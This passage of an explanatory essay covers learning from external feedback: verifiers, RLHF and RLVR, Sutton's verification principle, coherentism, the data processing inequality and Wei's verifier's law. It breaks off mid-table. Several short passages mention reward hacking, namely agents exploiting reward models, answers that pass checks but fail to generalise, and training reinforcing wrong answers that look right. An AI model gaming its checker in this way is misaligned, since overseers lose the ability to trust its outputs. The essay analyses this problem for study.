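# Learning from external feedback: why checkable answers matter and what changes without them

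## What does it mean for learning to be grounded in external truth?

Learning from external feedback means correcting a belief or a habit with information from outside the learner. A programmer gets this information all day, because code runs or crashes, usually within seconds, no matter how confident the programmer was. A careers adviser who steers an eighteen-year-old towards a law degree never finds out whether the advice was good, because the results emerge over the next twenty years, after the client has left. The adviser may well become more fluent and more certain with practice, but nothing that happens in the office could show that a favourite recommendation is a bad one.

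External feedback is information about whether an answer or action was right that does not come from the learner's own beliefs or outputs. Ground truth is the fact that the answer has to match, such as whether a program sorts every list correctly or whether a career adviser's client would have been happier as a surveyor. A verifier, or checker, is any procedure that accepts or rejects an answer. Examples include a test suite (a set of inputs paired with the outputs a correct program should give), an answer key, and a second language model told to mark the first one's work. Verifiers are used in place of ground truth but can disagree with it, since a program may pass forty tests and fail on an input nobody tried. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the one they want. For example, the adviser's employer might count how many clients leave the office satisfied, which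 is easy to do but has little to do with how those clients are doing at forty.

A false positive occurs when a verifier accepts a wrong answer. For example, if every list in a sorting test is already in order, a program that returns its input unchanged will pass. A false negative occurs when a verifier rejects a right answer, as when the key holds "1/2", the student writes "0.5", and a checker that compares characters marks it wrong. Calibration is the match between a learner's stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on a hundred different days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who announces 30 per cent every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Measuring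 a forecaster's calibration requires a record of the weather.

### Where the feedback comes from

Some feedback comes from records of what has already happened. A trainee radiologist can diagnose old scans, then check each diagnosis against the biopsy result. The result doesn't depend on the trainee's opinion, but the trainee can only use recorded cases and cannot find out what a different treatment would have done. Other feedback is the consequence of the learner's own actions, as when a programmer runs code and it crashes. Here the learner can choose what to try, and so can test exactly what they are unsure about. A third kind of feedback is other people's judgements, such as a teacher's mark or a customer's rating. These come from outside the learner, but they are only as reliable as the judge, who may share the learner's mistakes.

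In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) distinguish between training AI on judgements and training it on consequences. They use the term "human prejudgement" for an expert deciding whether a system's proposal is good without waiting to see what it leads to. They argue that a system trained on such judgements hits a ceiling, because it cannot discover a strategy that the rater fails to appreciate. They propose using grounded rewards instead, which are training signals that arise from the environment. People can supply these too, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was tasty, but an expert who scores the recipe just by reading it is prejudging.

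An eater's report on a cake is about as close to ground truth as one can get. A patient's report on a treatment is less reliable, because the patient may feel better while the disease advances. Silver and Sutton also list likes, sales and profit as grounded signals. Like the patient's report, these come from the world after the fact but are still proxies, and they can be the wrong things to maximise. Silver and Sutton recognise the problem and suggest letting users' satisfaction adjust which signals count and how much, which brings human opinion back in to a lesser extent.

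### Sutton's verification principle

Richard Sutton's *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) proposed the verification principle, that an AI can build up knowledge and keep it in order "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself". Sutton argued that if a system cannot tell whether it is working, people have to find and fix its errors, so it can never outgrow what they can monitor. He was criticizing the large databases of the time, such as CYC, into which people entered common-sense facts by hand. Such a database may contain the sentence "Birds have wings", but it has no way to check whether they do.

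Sutton's examples of partial success were game-playing programs. Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, tested whether a move was good by searching through the positions that could follow from it, so nobody had to tell it which moves to prefer. But it could not search to the end of the game, so it stopped at some depth and scored the position it had reached with a formula that people had tuned. It had no way to check that formula. Sutton contrasted it with TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that improved its own scoring.

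TD-Gammon shows how little external feedback can be enough. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that takes a backgammon position and produces an estimate $Y$ of how the game will end. The program plays both sides. After each move, the training rule moves the network's estimate for the earlier position closer to its estimate for the next one, in proportion to the difference $Y_{t+1} - Y_t$. Until the game ends, the program is correcting guesses with other guesses. Then the actual result $z$ replaces the next estimate, and the correction becomes $z - Y_f$, where $Y_f$ is the estimate for the final position. This result is the only feedback from outside the network, and over many thousands of games its influence spreads back to the opening moves.

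A network trained in this way, given only the raw board as input, reached about the level of Neurogammon after 200,000 games against itself. Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, had learned from recorded expert games and had expert concepts built into its input. When Tesauro gave the new program those same concepts, it surpassed every earlier backgammon program, and a later version lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. The strongest versions combined human knowledge with self-play, so the parity with Neurogammon is clearer evidence of what a program can learn from outcomes alone than the close result against Robertie. Tesauro also pointed out that backgammon players had almost unanimously held some beliefs they later came to think were plainly wrong, and that a program that imitates experts learns their errors too.

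Backgammon is an easy setting for learning because the rules are known exactly and every game has a clear result. Sutton complained that planning programs took for granted their model of what each action would do, which is harmless in chess but doesn't work for questions like whether a colleague will be in her office when you call.

Sutton used the word "itself" in his principle to mean that no person should have to step in. He did not mean that a system can establish the truth by consulting its own opinion again. TD-Gammon, for example, needed the result of the game. A language model that rereads its own answer has no such result to check against, and *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) says that self-checking methods miss the errors a model makes consistently.

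### A chair, a dictionary and two senses of "grounded"

In a companion note written the day before, Sutton (2001) asked what a chair is. A robot with a camera might have a detector that lights up at the sight of chairs. This connects its symbol for "chair" to perception, but if the detector fires at a cardboard box, the robot cannot discover the mistake, so people must keep telling it which things are chairs. If the robot also has a routine for sitting down and a way to measure whether it succeeded, it can try to sit on the box, fail, and revise. It then has a test for "sittable thing" and can maintain that category without help. Sutton thought most robots of the day were stuck at the earlier stage. A robot might label something a doorway, fail to get through it, and not use that failure the next time it looked for a doorway.

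Many philosophers and cognitive scientists have used "grounding" to mean the connection to perception. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, not just to the people reading its output. He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where words are defined only by other words. He proposed tying elementary symbols to the senses through stored analogues of how objects look and detectors for the features that separate, say, horses from donkeys. He expected that creatures learn most of those features from experience, so in practice his concern and Sutton's overlap.

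The two concerns are still different. Harnad's problem is about meaning, and philosophers still dispute it. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) separated five notions of grounding and classed Harnad's solution as sensorimotor grounding. They found it insufficient because it ties one internal representation to another without explaining how either connects to the world. They were concerned with reference, the relation by which "Paris" picks out Paris, and argued that some language models may achieve it without a body or a camera. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) looks for the source of any such reference in the traces that human talk about the world has left in text.

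We can leave that dispute open here, because a meaningful sentence can still be false, as "The moon is hollow" is. From here on, learning counts as grounded in external truth when information from outside the learner can expose its mistakes and the learner changes as a result. Sutton called this property "verifiable" in 2001 and used "grounded" for the weaker link to perception. His 2025 essay with Silver uses "grounded" in a sense much closer to the stronger one.

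### How a language model gets its feedback

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers run the model over a vast amount of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable in that context. The usual penalty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the actual token. This penalty is about 1.6 when the probability is 20 per cent and about 0.2 when it is 80 per cent.

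Predicting the next token of human text gives a model a vast amount of external feedback, but it only shows what somebody wrote. If a web page names Sydney as the capital of Australia, training penalizes a model for expecting "Canberra". In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 conversation with the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton went further and argued that language models have no ground truth at all, since nothing in their set-up defines the right thing to say. Patel objected that predicting the next token and updating on the surprise is exactly what Sutton was asking for. Sutton replied that the token is what the model should say, whereas a prediction, in his sense, is about what the world will do in response.

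Sutton seems to overstate his case here. There is a fact about which word came next, and the model learns from it. Most writers get the capital of Australia right, so a model that predicts writers well will usually get it right too. That is already more unverified knowledge than his 2001 principle would lead one to expect. But pretraining has no step in which the model asserts something and finds out whether it is true. Patel also suggested that imitation gives a model a starting point good enough to be right some of the time, and that the model can then learn from experience. Sutton rejected this as a general approach, though he allowed that mathematics is different and that a model there can have the goal of finding a proof. Still, Patel's suggestion fairly describes what developers do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains in capability increasingly come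 from post-training, the techniques that developers apply after pretraining.

Reinforcement learning is one of those techniques. In ordinary supervised learning, as Tesauro explained, a teacher signal gives the correct output for every input. In reinforcement learning the learner produces an output and gets back only a number, the reward, for how good it was. With a language model, the developers have the model attempt a problem several times. Each complete attempt is a rollout, and the model, seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability, is the policy. If two attempts in eight earn a reward, training makes outputs like those two more likely and the other six less so. Nobody shows the model a correct solution. It has to stumble on one, which is why the starting point matters. The objective that training tries to make as large as possible is, in the standard form,

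$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a rollout, $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $r$ the reward, so the left-hand term is the average reward. The right-hand term measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference copy of the model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

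In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), $r$ comes indirectly from people. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and use its output as the reward. This reward may be wrong because the raters prefer a wrong answer or because the reward model mispredicts their choice. Human feedback of this kind is usually what Silver and Sutton call prejudgement, because raters judge an answer without seeing its consequences. For example, someone rating medical advice does not wait to see whether the patient recovers.

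Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, uses the same formula but gets $r$ from a different source. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, replaced the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. *DéjàQ* (2026) explains that the function may compare the model's answer with a known one for mathematics, or run a test suite for code. People still choose the problems and write the tests before training, so their judgement still affects the reward, though it stays fixed while the model trains. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) therefore goes a little far in crediting the method with eliminating the subjectivity of RLHF. A compiler, the program that translates source code into something a machine can run, accepts any code that obeys the rules of the language, even if that code does the wrong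 job. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore goes too far in claiming that a model cannot trick a compiler, and the same survey warns of solutions that pass verification but fail to generalise.

RLVR also needs a verifier that is practical to run thousands of times. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives one example of a task that is easy to verify and one that is hard. Checking a proposed answer to a competition mathematics problem is trivial with the answer key at hand. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but testing whether it is good for people would take years.

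## How far can a learner correct itself by thought alone?

People catch some of their own mistakes by thinking. A woman who believes her passport is in her desk, and then remembers emptying the desk last week, knows without getting up that either the belief or the memory must be wrong. But she doesn't know which, and she has to look in the desk to find out.

Some philosophers, called coherentists, give this kind of internal checking a much larger role. They hold that a belief is justified by its fit with the believer's other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates fit with three facts about a robbery suspect: he was at the scene, he has the same type of gun as the robber, and he paid a lot of money into his bank the day after. None of these facts follows from the other two, but each is more probable if the other two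 are true. C. I. Lewis defined coherence in roughly this way in 1946.

According to the isolation objection, a set of beliefs could fit together perfectly and have no contact with the world. A good detective novel, for example, is at least as coherent as most police files. Coherence also leaves too many possibilities open. Ten independent yes-or-no questions have 1,024 consistent sets of answers, only one of which is entirely correct. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) noted that coherentists had not agreed on how to deal with the objection.

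One reply is that agreement is evidence, as when several weak witnesses together convict someone. Its strength depends on how the witnesses reached their answers. Suppose one of ten equally likely suspects is guilty, and two witnesses both name Smith. If each witness independently picks out the culprit 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise names one of the other nine at random, the probability that Smith did it is about 95 per cent. If the second witness merely repeated what he heard from the first, it is 60 per cent. If both were guessing, it is still 10 per cent. So agreement between independent witnesses can turn weak evidence into strong evidence, but only if their reports depend on the facts to begin with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most leading coherentists therefore give a special role to beliefs that are close to experience.

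### Beliefs that turn up uninvited

In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), Laurence BonJour tried to give experience a role without giving up coherentism. Hauptli (2013), in *Lectures on Bonjour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 8*, quotes him as requiring some argument that people who follow a theory of justification are likely to arrive at the truth. BonJour's argument relied on "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which arise without inference. In his example, which Hauptli gives in the *Supplement* to the lectures, a person looks at a desk and believes, without reasoning, that a red book is there. The world causes the belief, but BonJour held that her other beliefs justify it, such as the belief that she is usually right about colours and shapes in good light.

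BonJour then required any system of beliefs about the world to include laws that treat many kinds of spontaneous belief as reliable. He called this the Observation Requirement. He argued that if the system stays coherent while someone takes in such beliefs for years, the best explanation is that it describes the world more or less correctly. The beliefs arriving from outside would soon contradict a made-up system.

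Susan Haack argued in *Coherentism Discomposed* that the requirement is ambiguous. It may mean only that a person must believe she has reliable spontaneous beliefs, and a fantasist can believe that too. Or it may mean that experience must actually feed beliefs into the system, in which case something other than a belief provides part of the justification and the theory is no longer coherentist. In *Haack on Justification and Experience* (1997), BonJour admitted that his defence had relied on an awareness of one's own beliefs that a coherentist isn't entitled to. His argument is still quite a good account of how people discover errors, but they discover them through beliefs they didn't choose.

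In *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983), Donald Davidson argued that only a belief can be a reason for another belief, so it is a mistake to look for a justification outside belief. A sensation can cause someone to believe that it is raining, but he held that causing a belief doesn't justify it. He accepted that a coherent set of beliefs may be false, but answered the isolation objection by arguing that most of anyone's beliefs have to be true, because of how we work out what people believe. If a stranger says "plosk" whenever it rains, we take the word to mean rain. Someone whose beliefs were nearly all false would give us nothing to match his words with, so Davidson concluded that there couldn't be such a person.

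Even if Davidson is right, his argument doesn't help anyone correct a particular mistake. A doctor whose beliefs are 99 per cent true may still be bleeding patients to cure their fevers, and the argument offers no way to tell which beliefs are false. The argument also depends on the world having caused the doctor's beliefs all along.

John McDowell argued in *Mind and World* (1994) that if experience only causes beliefs, it can excuse them but can't justify them. His solution was that experience already has the form of a thought. When someone sees that a book is red, she can believe exactly what she sees, but she doesn't have to. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line looks longer than the other even to someone who has measured both and knows they are equal. Experience is therefore not a belief, but it can still give someone a reason for one.

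McDowell may well have the better account of justification, but a learner can improve without anyone settling that question. The result of each game changed TD-Gammon's parameters, and its play improved, whether or not a result counts as a reason. Davidson and McDowell agreed that the world acts on what people believe, though they disagreed about what to call this influence.

### Peirce on settling opinion

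A century earlier, the American philosopher Charles Peirce had asked how people get rid of doubt, and in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877) he described four methods. The method of tenacity is to hold on to a belief and avoid anything that might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. Under the method of authority, a state or church decides what people must believe and punishes those who disagree. In the a priori method, people talk freely and settle on whatever they find agreeable to reason. The method of science is to let opinion depend on something "upon which our thinking has no effect".

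Peirce thought that tenacity fails because people meet others who think differently and realize that those opinions may be as good as their own. Authority fails when they learn that other countries and centuries have taught other doctrines. The a priori method comes closest to correction by thought alone, and Peirce respected it more, but he said it turns inquiry into something like the development of taste. For example, Plato found it reasonable that the distances between the heavenly spheres should match the lengths of strings that make harmonious chords, while Kepler, early on, preferred to derive them from the regular solids. Conversation can't decide between the two if all that counts is which one people like. Peirce argued that the a priori method may remove some accidental influences on opinion but magnifies others.

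Peirce's argument is awkward in one place, because he also held that the only aim of inquiry is to settle opinion. A firm belief, he thought, satisfies us whether or not it is true. If so, tenacity is a fine method for anyone who can manage it, and Peirce admitted that he saw nothing to say against such a person. Someone who wrongly expects to go to heaven, for example, will never be disappointed. He eventually answered that people do want their opinions to agree with the facts, and that only the method of science gives them any reason to expect this. The method of science is also the only one of the four that a person can follow badly. Tenacity, for instance, requires only holding on to a belief, so anyone who does that is following it correctly.

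### The data processing inequality

Information theory has a precise version of the isolation objection. Let $W$ be a fact about the world, $D$ the data a learner has received, and $Z$ whatever the learner produces from them after any amount of thought. The mutual information between $W$ and $D$ measures how much, on average, seeing $D$ reduces uncertainty about $W$:

$$I(W;D)=\sum_{w,d} p(w,d)\,\log_2\frac{p(w,d)}{p(w)\,p(d)}$$

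The unit is the bit, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. The data processing inequality states that if $W$ affects $Z$ only through $D$, then

$$I(W;Z)\le I(W;D)$$

The proof is short. There are two ways to add up what $D$ and $Z$ together reveal about $W$, depending on which comes first (the bar means "given"):

$$I(W;D)+I(W;Z\mid D)=I(W;Z)+I(W;D\mid Z)$$

The second term on the left is zero, because $Z$ gives no information about $W$ beyond what $D$ already gives. The last term on the right can't be negative. So $I(W;Z)$ can't be larger than $I(W;D)$.

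Suppose a coin lands heads either 70 or 30 per cent of the time, and both are equally likely beforehand. Finding out which kind of coin it is takes one bit of information. A single flip supplies about 0.12 bits on average, and ten flips supply about 0.68. No analysis of those ten flips can extract more than that on average, however long it takes.

Simulating data from an estimate can make the estimate look more certain without adding any evidence. Someone flips a coin of unknown bias ten times, gets seven heads, and estimates the probability of heads at 0.7. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the estimate, is $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/10}\approx0.145$. The coin could easily be fair, since a fair coin gives seven or more heads in ten flips about 17 per cent of the time. She then simulates a thousand flips on a computer, with the probability of heads set to 0.7, and treats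 the results as new data. The formula now gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/1000}\approx0.0145$. If she believes it, she will rule out a fair coin, because 0.5 is nearly fourteen standard errors from 0.7.

But the simulated flips come from her own estimate, so she has learned only that a coin with a 0.7 probability of heads comes up heads about 70 per cent of the time. The new estimate may be nearer the truth, but on average it is slightly worse, because the simulation adds noise. If the true probability is 0.7, the typical error rises from 0.1449 to 0.1456. A thousand flips of the actual coin would have made the error ten times smaller. A language model that trains on its own unselected answers is in much the same position as she is.

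The inequality is less restrictive than it looks, because $D$ includes everything that has reached the learner. For a language model, that means all the training text, the choices people made in selecting it, and whatever they knew when they designed the network. These may imply much about the world that nobody has worked out yet.

### What computation can add

Computation matters because people often have all the information they need and still don't know the answer. If someone multiplies two large random primes and publishes the product, the product determines the primes, so factoring it adds no information in the sense above. Yet a good deal of encryption is secure only because nobody can factor such products in a reasonable time. Mutual information measures what a reasoner could extract with unlimited time, which no real reasoner has.

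Peirce described the purpose of reasoning as finding out something we don't know from what we already know. Euclid's assumptions already implied that there is no largest prime, but somebody had to find the proof. People can also make discoveries from old observations. Kepler worked from Tycho Brahe's records of where the planets had been, and by Peirce's account he tried twenty-two hypotheses before he hit on the right orbit. He couldn't change the recorded positions, and they ruled out his earlier attempts.

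AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, shows how much a learner can get from rules alone. Its programmers gave it the rules of chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess) and no human games. For any position, its neural network produces a prediction $v$ of the result and a probability $p_a$ for each possible move $a$. Before each move, the program uses the rules to explore many continuations, mostly those that the network rates highly, and comes out with improved probabilities $\pi_a$. It plays both sides to the end of the game, where the rules determine the result $z$. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

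$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

together with a small penalty on large parameters. The first term brings the prediction closer to the actual result. The second brings the network's first impression of each move closer to the verdict it reached after searching. A better network makes the next search better, and so on. The program found fundamentally new strategies in chess and Go, and Silver and Sutton credit it with changing how people play both games.

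None of this violates the inequality, because the rules of chess fix which moves are best in every position and so already implied whatever AlphaZero found out about good play. Its simulator was also exact, since a program that follows the rules of chess is playing chess. If the programmers had mistakenly allowed players to castle out of check, AlphaZero would have learned to play a slightly different game very well, and no amount of self-play would have exposed the error. Self-play also could not have taught it how a particular grandmaster plays when short of time, because the rules don't determine that.

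Most empirical questions are like the one about the grandmaster. A simulation of a drug in the body contains what its builders knew about the body. If they left out an enzyme that breaks the drug down, running the simulation for longer makes the answer more precise but still wrong. The simulation may still be very useful for finding unnoticed consequences of known chemistry or choosing which experiment to run, but researchers still have to test the drug in patients. Silver and Sutton suggest using measurements from a materials simulator as a grounded reward for an AI scientist looking for stronger materials. This seems generous, because those measurements depend on the physics that people put into the simulator, and the real material might still break.

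### Closed systems and open ones

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, is much more optimistic about what a learner can do without outside help. He imagines an agent in a closed system that receives nothing from the world. An outside observer judges the agent's performance but can't communicate with it, so all the agent's feedback must come from proxies inside the system. Schaul argues that the agent can master any skill if it has enough computing power, broad enough experience, and informative feedback that stays aligned with the observer's judgement. He calls this process Socratic learning when the agent learns by producing language and taking it back in as input.

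Schaul's worked example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. The closed system contains an agent, a program that checks proofs, and a collection of mathematical statements. The agent gets a point for each new proof that passes, and it can propose smaller results as stepping stones. Its stock of proved results might eventually grow to include the Riemann hypothesis. As with AlphaZero, nothing needs to come in from outside. Schaul notes, however, that the example avoids most of the difficulty with feedback, because a program can reliably check mathematical proofs.

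Schaul doesn't think anyone has an equivalent for language in general. Next-token prediction is tied to real text but can't take a model beyond it. Human preferences would have to come from outside, so the system would no longer be closed. A reward model trained on those preferences can sit inside the system, but the agent may learn to exploit it, and it becomes less reliable as the agent's outputs drift away from the examples the reward model was trained on. Schaul points out that reinforcement learning can use feedback to correct an agent's behaviour but can't correct the feedback itself.

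Schaul proposes having the agent play many narrow language games, each with its own scoring rule, while another critic decides which games are worth playing. This critic can judge a game by its effects on the agent and drop it if they are bad, which seems easier than grading every sentence. But the critic is still inside the closed system and still has to recognize whether the agent has improved.

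Schaul asks readers to imagine Socrates and his disciples holding a discussion that continues undisturbed for thousands of years. They might well have worked out much of modern mathematics, but they could not have deduced that Jupiter has moons, and a critic able to mark their answers on that question would already have to know about Jupiter. Schaul's conditional claim is probably right, but for questions about the world, giving aligned feedback requires much of the knowledge that the agent was supposed to acquire. When Schaul sets the closed system aside and considers building a superhuman AI, he says that people would want to keep checking it.

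Silver and Sutton warn against closed systems because an agent without grounding in real-world data becomes an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge. An agent that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one that had learned from people 1,000 years ago might have explained it by God. They argue that it took experiments to get past each way of thinking.

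"Welcome to the Era of Experience" is surely right that learning physics requires observation. But it also lists new theorems among the insights that existing human data can't capture, and proving theorems doesn't require observation. Its leading example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof checker. The checker only had to work out what followed from the axioms. AlphaProof's success is therefore strong evidence that AI can go beyond the proofs people have written down, but much weaker evidence that the same approach will find out which of two drugs works.

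Silver and Sutton recognise that systems such as AlphaZero didn't carry over from simulators to reality, where problems are open-ended and rewards are hard to define. They want agents to predict the effects of their own actions and correct those predictions when they see what happens. A health assistant might predict how a user's sleep will change if it recommends a gym, and then check how the user actually sleeps. That is external feedback, but it takes weeks to arrive, and something other than the gym, such as a new baby, could change the user's sleep in the meantime.

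Silver has since started Ineffable Intelligence, a company that does without human data. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes agents that learn only from an environment, with no pretraining. Sequoia is an investor in the company, so it has reason to favor the idea. How well the approach works beyond games will depend on the environment, because an agent that starts from nothing learns any mistakes in its simulator and has no other knowledge to check them against.

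### Can a system discover anything without testing it?

In 2026, Sutton made a related argument about discovery, reported in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. He divided discovery into producing different options (variation), testing them (evaluation) and keeping the ones that work (selective retention). He argued that ordinary generative models produce plenty of variety but can't evaluate which of their new ideas are good. A good idea may appear, but unless something identifies it as good, it "flickers away and is lost".

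Sutton's argument is hard to apply to current language models because RLVR already looks very much like variation, evaluation and selective retention. But his argument allows for this, since it was aimed at models that don't evaluate their own output as they run. He counted AlphaGo, AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code among the systems capable of true discovery. His claim is therefore narrower than the headline suggests. It is also close to true by definition, since a system that never tests anything could make a discovery only by accident and couldn't identify it as one.

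When a trained model answers a new question without a checker, nothing outside the model tests that answer. But having its attempts checked during training may have made it better at noticing when an argument is going wrong, just as studying hundreds of games with a computer makes a chess player better at playing without one. Sutton's argument gives no reason to think that this judgement is worthless, though it is probably most useful on questions like the ones in training.

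Other critics accept that the evaluation takes place but question how much it adds. *Position: RL Should Be Used to Adjust Foundation Models, NOT Abused* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to do things it can already do. Patel, restating Sutton's case in *Thoughts on Sutton*, adds that people build the environments in which models practise. A pass-or-fail verdict also provides at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. A reader commenting on the post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* noted that imitation provides information with every token.

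One bit about whether a model's own attempt worked may still be more useful to it than a page of text on something it already knows. The kind of information that bit can carry depends on the checker. When a model's program fails a test, the computer has worked out a consequence of the code, the test and the rules of the programming language, much as AlphaZero worked out consequences of the rules of chess. When a chemist makes a compound that a model proposed and it won't dissolve, she may have learned something that no text or rule available to the model implied. The Decoder calls it an open question how far Sutton's loop can extend beyond programming, games and other clearly testable tasks. In chemistry, that will depend a good deal on how quickly someone can make the compound.

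## What makes some tasks easier to check than others?

A chemist may need weeks to make and test a new compound, but anyone can check a finished sudoku in a couple of minutes. A sudoku is a nine-by-nine grid with some digits already in place, which the solver has to complete so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9. Solving it may take an hour of trial and error. Checking it only requires reading 27 sets of nine digits and confirming that the original digits are unchanged.

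The gap can be far larger. Nobody has a practical way to factor the product of two 1,000-digit primes, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second, as *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out. Some web searches have a similar gap. A question might ask for a novelist who trained as a vet, won a certain prize and died in Lisbon. Finding her could mean reading hundreds of pages, but checking a name takes only a few. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted how often models used tools such as web search to find answers and to check them. On most tasks, checking required less tool use, and the gap grew as the questions got harder.

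Some tasks may seem as hard to check as to solve only because nobody has found a shortcut yet. The obvious way to check the product of two matrices (square tables of numbers) is to multiply them again, but Rūsiņš Freivalds published a faster way in the 1970s. To check whether $AB=C$, you pick a random column $x$ of zeros and ones and compare $A(Bx)$ with $Cx$. A wrong $C$ passes at most half the time, so it passes twenty rounds less than once in a million. For tables with 1,000 rows, twenty rounds take about 60 million steps, while multiplying them again in the ordinary way takes a billion. *When Does Verification Pay Off* (2025), which measured how well language models check solutions, found that sudoku was easy to verify relative to solving it but said matrix multiplication offers no such shortcut, although Freivalds's method is one.

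Checking work is sometimes harder than producing it. For example, checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. An O'Reilly article describes how the software developer Tim Bray read an AI-written biography of himself and found many subtle errors that nobody else would have noticed.

### Wei's verifier's law

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed the "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He added that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He listed five properties that make a task verifiable. One of his examples, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length one, has all five. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions and keeps the best, has worked on this problem.

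Wei's first property is objective truth, meaning that everyone agrees what a good solution is. Here, a smaller outer hexagon is better, provided that the eleven fit. A computer can check one arrangement in seconds (speed) and thousands at once (scale). There is little noise, because the measured size is exactly what people want to reduce. The reward is continuous, because a slightly smaller hexagon gets a slightly better score, so the score shows when the system is getting closer.

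Wei argued that the law holds because a neural network learns most when training can adjust it many times and each adjustment carries a lot of information. A slow check allows fewer adjustments, and a noisy one makes each adjustment less useful. He admitted that most popular AI tests lack a continuous reward, since an answer is either right or wrong, but suggested averaging the results over many problems to get one.

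### Preparing the check in advance

Wei's example of the answer key shows that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. *Rethinking Verifiability* argues that without the key, checking the answer to a competition problem is almost as hard as solving it, because the answer alone shows so little of how it was reached. Written working helps, since a reader can check it for mistakes.

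Somebody has to solve a problem to write its answer key, but only once. Test suites have the same advantage. Suppose a reviewer takes 20 minutes to read a program and three hours to write good tests for the task. Writing the tests wastes time if she has only one program to check, but it breaks even at nine, and a training run may check many thousands.

In March 2026 Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, described how Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used an AI agent to speed up Liquid, the company's software for filling in web page templates. Lütke had a script to measure speed and 974 tests to show whether a change broke something. After about 120 automated experiments, Liquid ran 53 per cent faster on the benchmark. Without the tests, someone would have had to read every change to check that Liquid still worked.

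Some preparation makes checking only a little easier. Wei suggested that if the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones would speed up the marking, but an obscure name would still take research. Somebody also has to decide what counts as correct, and Alperen Keles (2025), in *Verification is Not the Silver Bullet*, doubted that two people would ever write exactly the same tests for the same system. The answer key covers only the problems in it, so its value for new questions depends on whether the skills a model learns in training carry over to them.

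### What Wei's list leaves out

Wei's properties describe games and programs well, but medicine and research raise other difficulties. One is that people often never see the result of the option they didn't take. A sudoku solver who can't decide between a 4 and a 7 can try both. A doctor who prescribes a cough syrup doesn't find out how the same patient would have done without it. If 80 per cent of coughs clear up within three weeks whatever people take, a useless syrup will seem to work four times out of five. Treating more patients won't expose the mistake, because the success rate will just get closer to 80 per cent. The doctor needs to compare the treated patients with similar patients who didn't take the syrup.

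A judgement can also change the outcome it predicts. If doctors decide that a patient in intensive care can't survive and withdraw treatment, he will probably die, and the record will suggest that they were right. The opposite happens when a town hears a flood warning, piles up sandbags and stays dry, so that a good forecast looks like a false alarm.

People may disagree about what makes an answer good. Wei defined objective truth as agreement about what good solutions are, but people can also disagree about questions that have a true answer, such as whether a painting is a forgery. Two experts may agree about who painted it, when and how, and still disagree about whether it is good.

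Finally, someone may gain by deceiving the checker. A proof checker follows fixed rules and, in the words of *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), "cannot be flattered". People who judge grant applications can be much easier to deceive, and applicants have good reason to try. Training can put a model in a similar position, because it reinforces whatever passes the check, including a wrong answer that looks right.

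The table compares five tasks on Wei's five properties and these four. The medical recommendation is whether someone with a worn knee should have it replaced, the diet is Wei's example of bison and broccoli, and the research agenda is a laboratory's ten-year plan.

| Property | Sudoku | Program with tests | Medical recommendation | New diet | Research agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes | Yes, once someone has said what the program should do | Yes, about pain, movement and complications | Yes, about illness and death | Partly: experiments succeed or fail, but their importance is a judgement |
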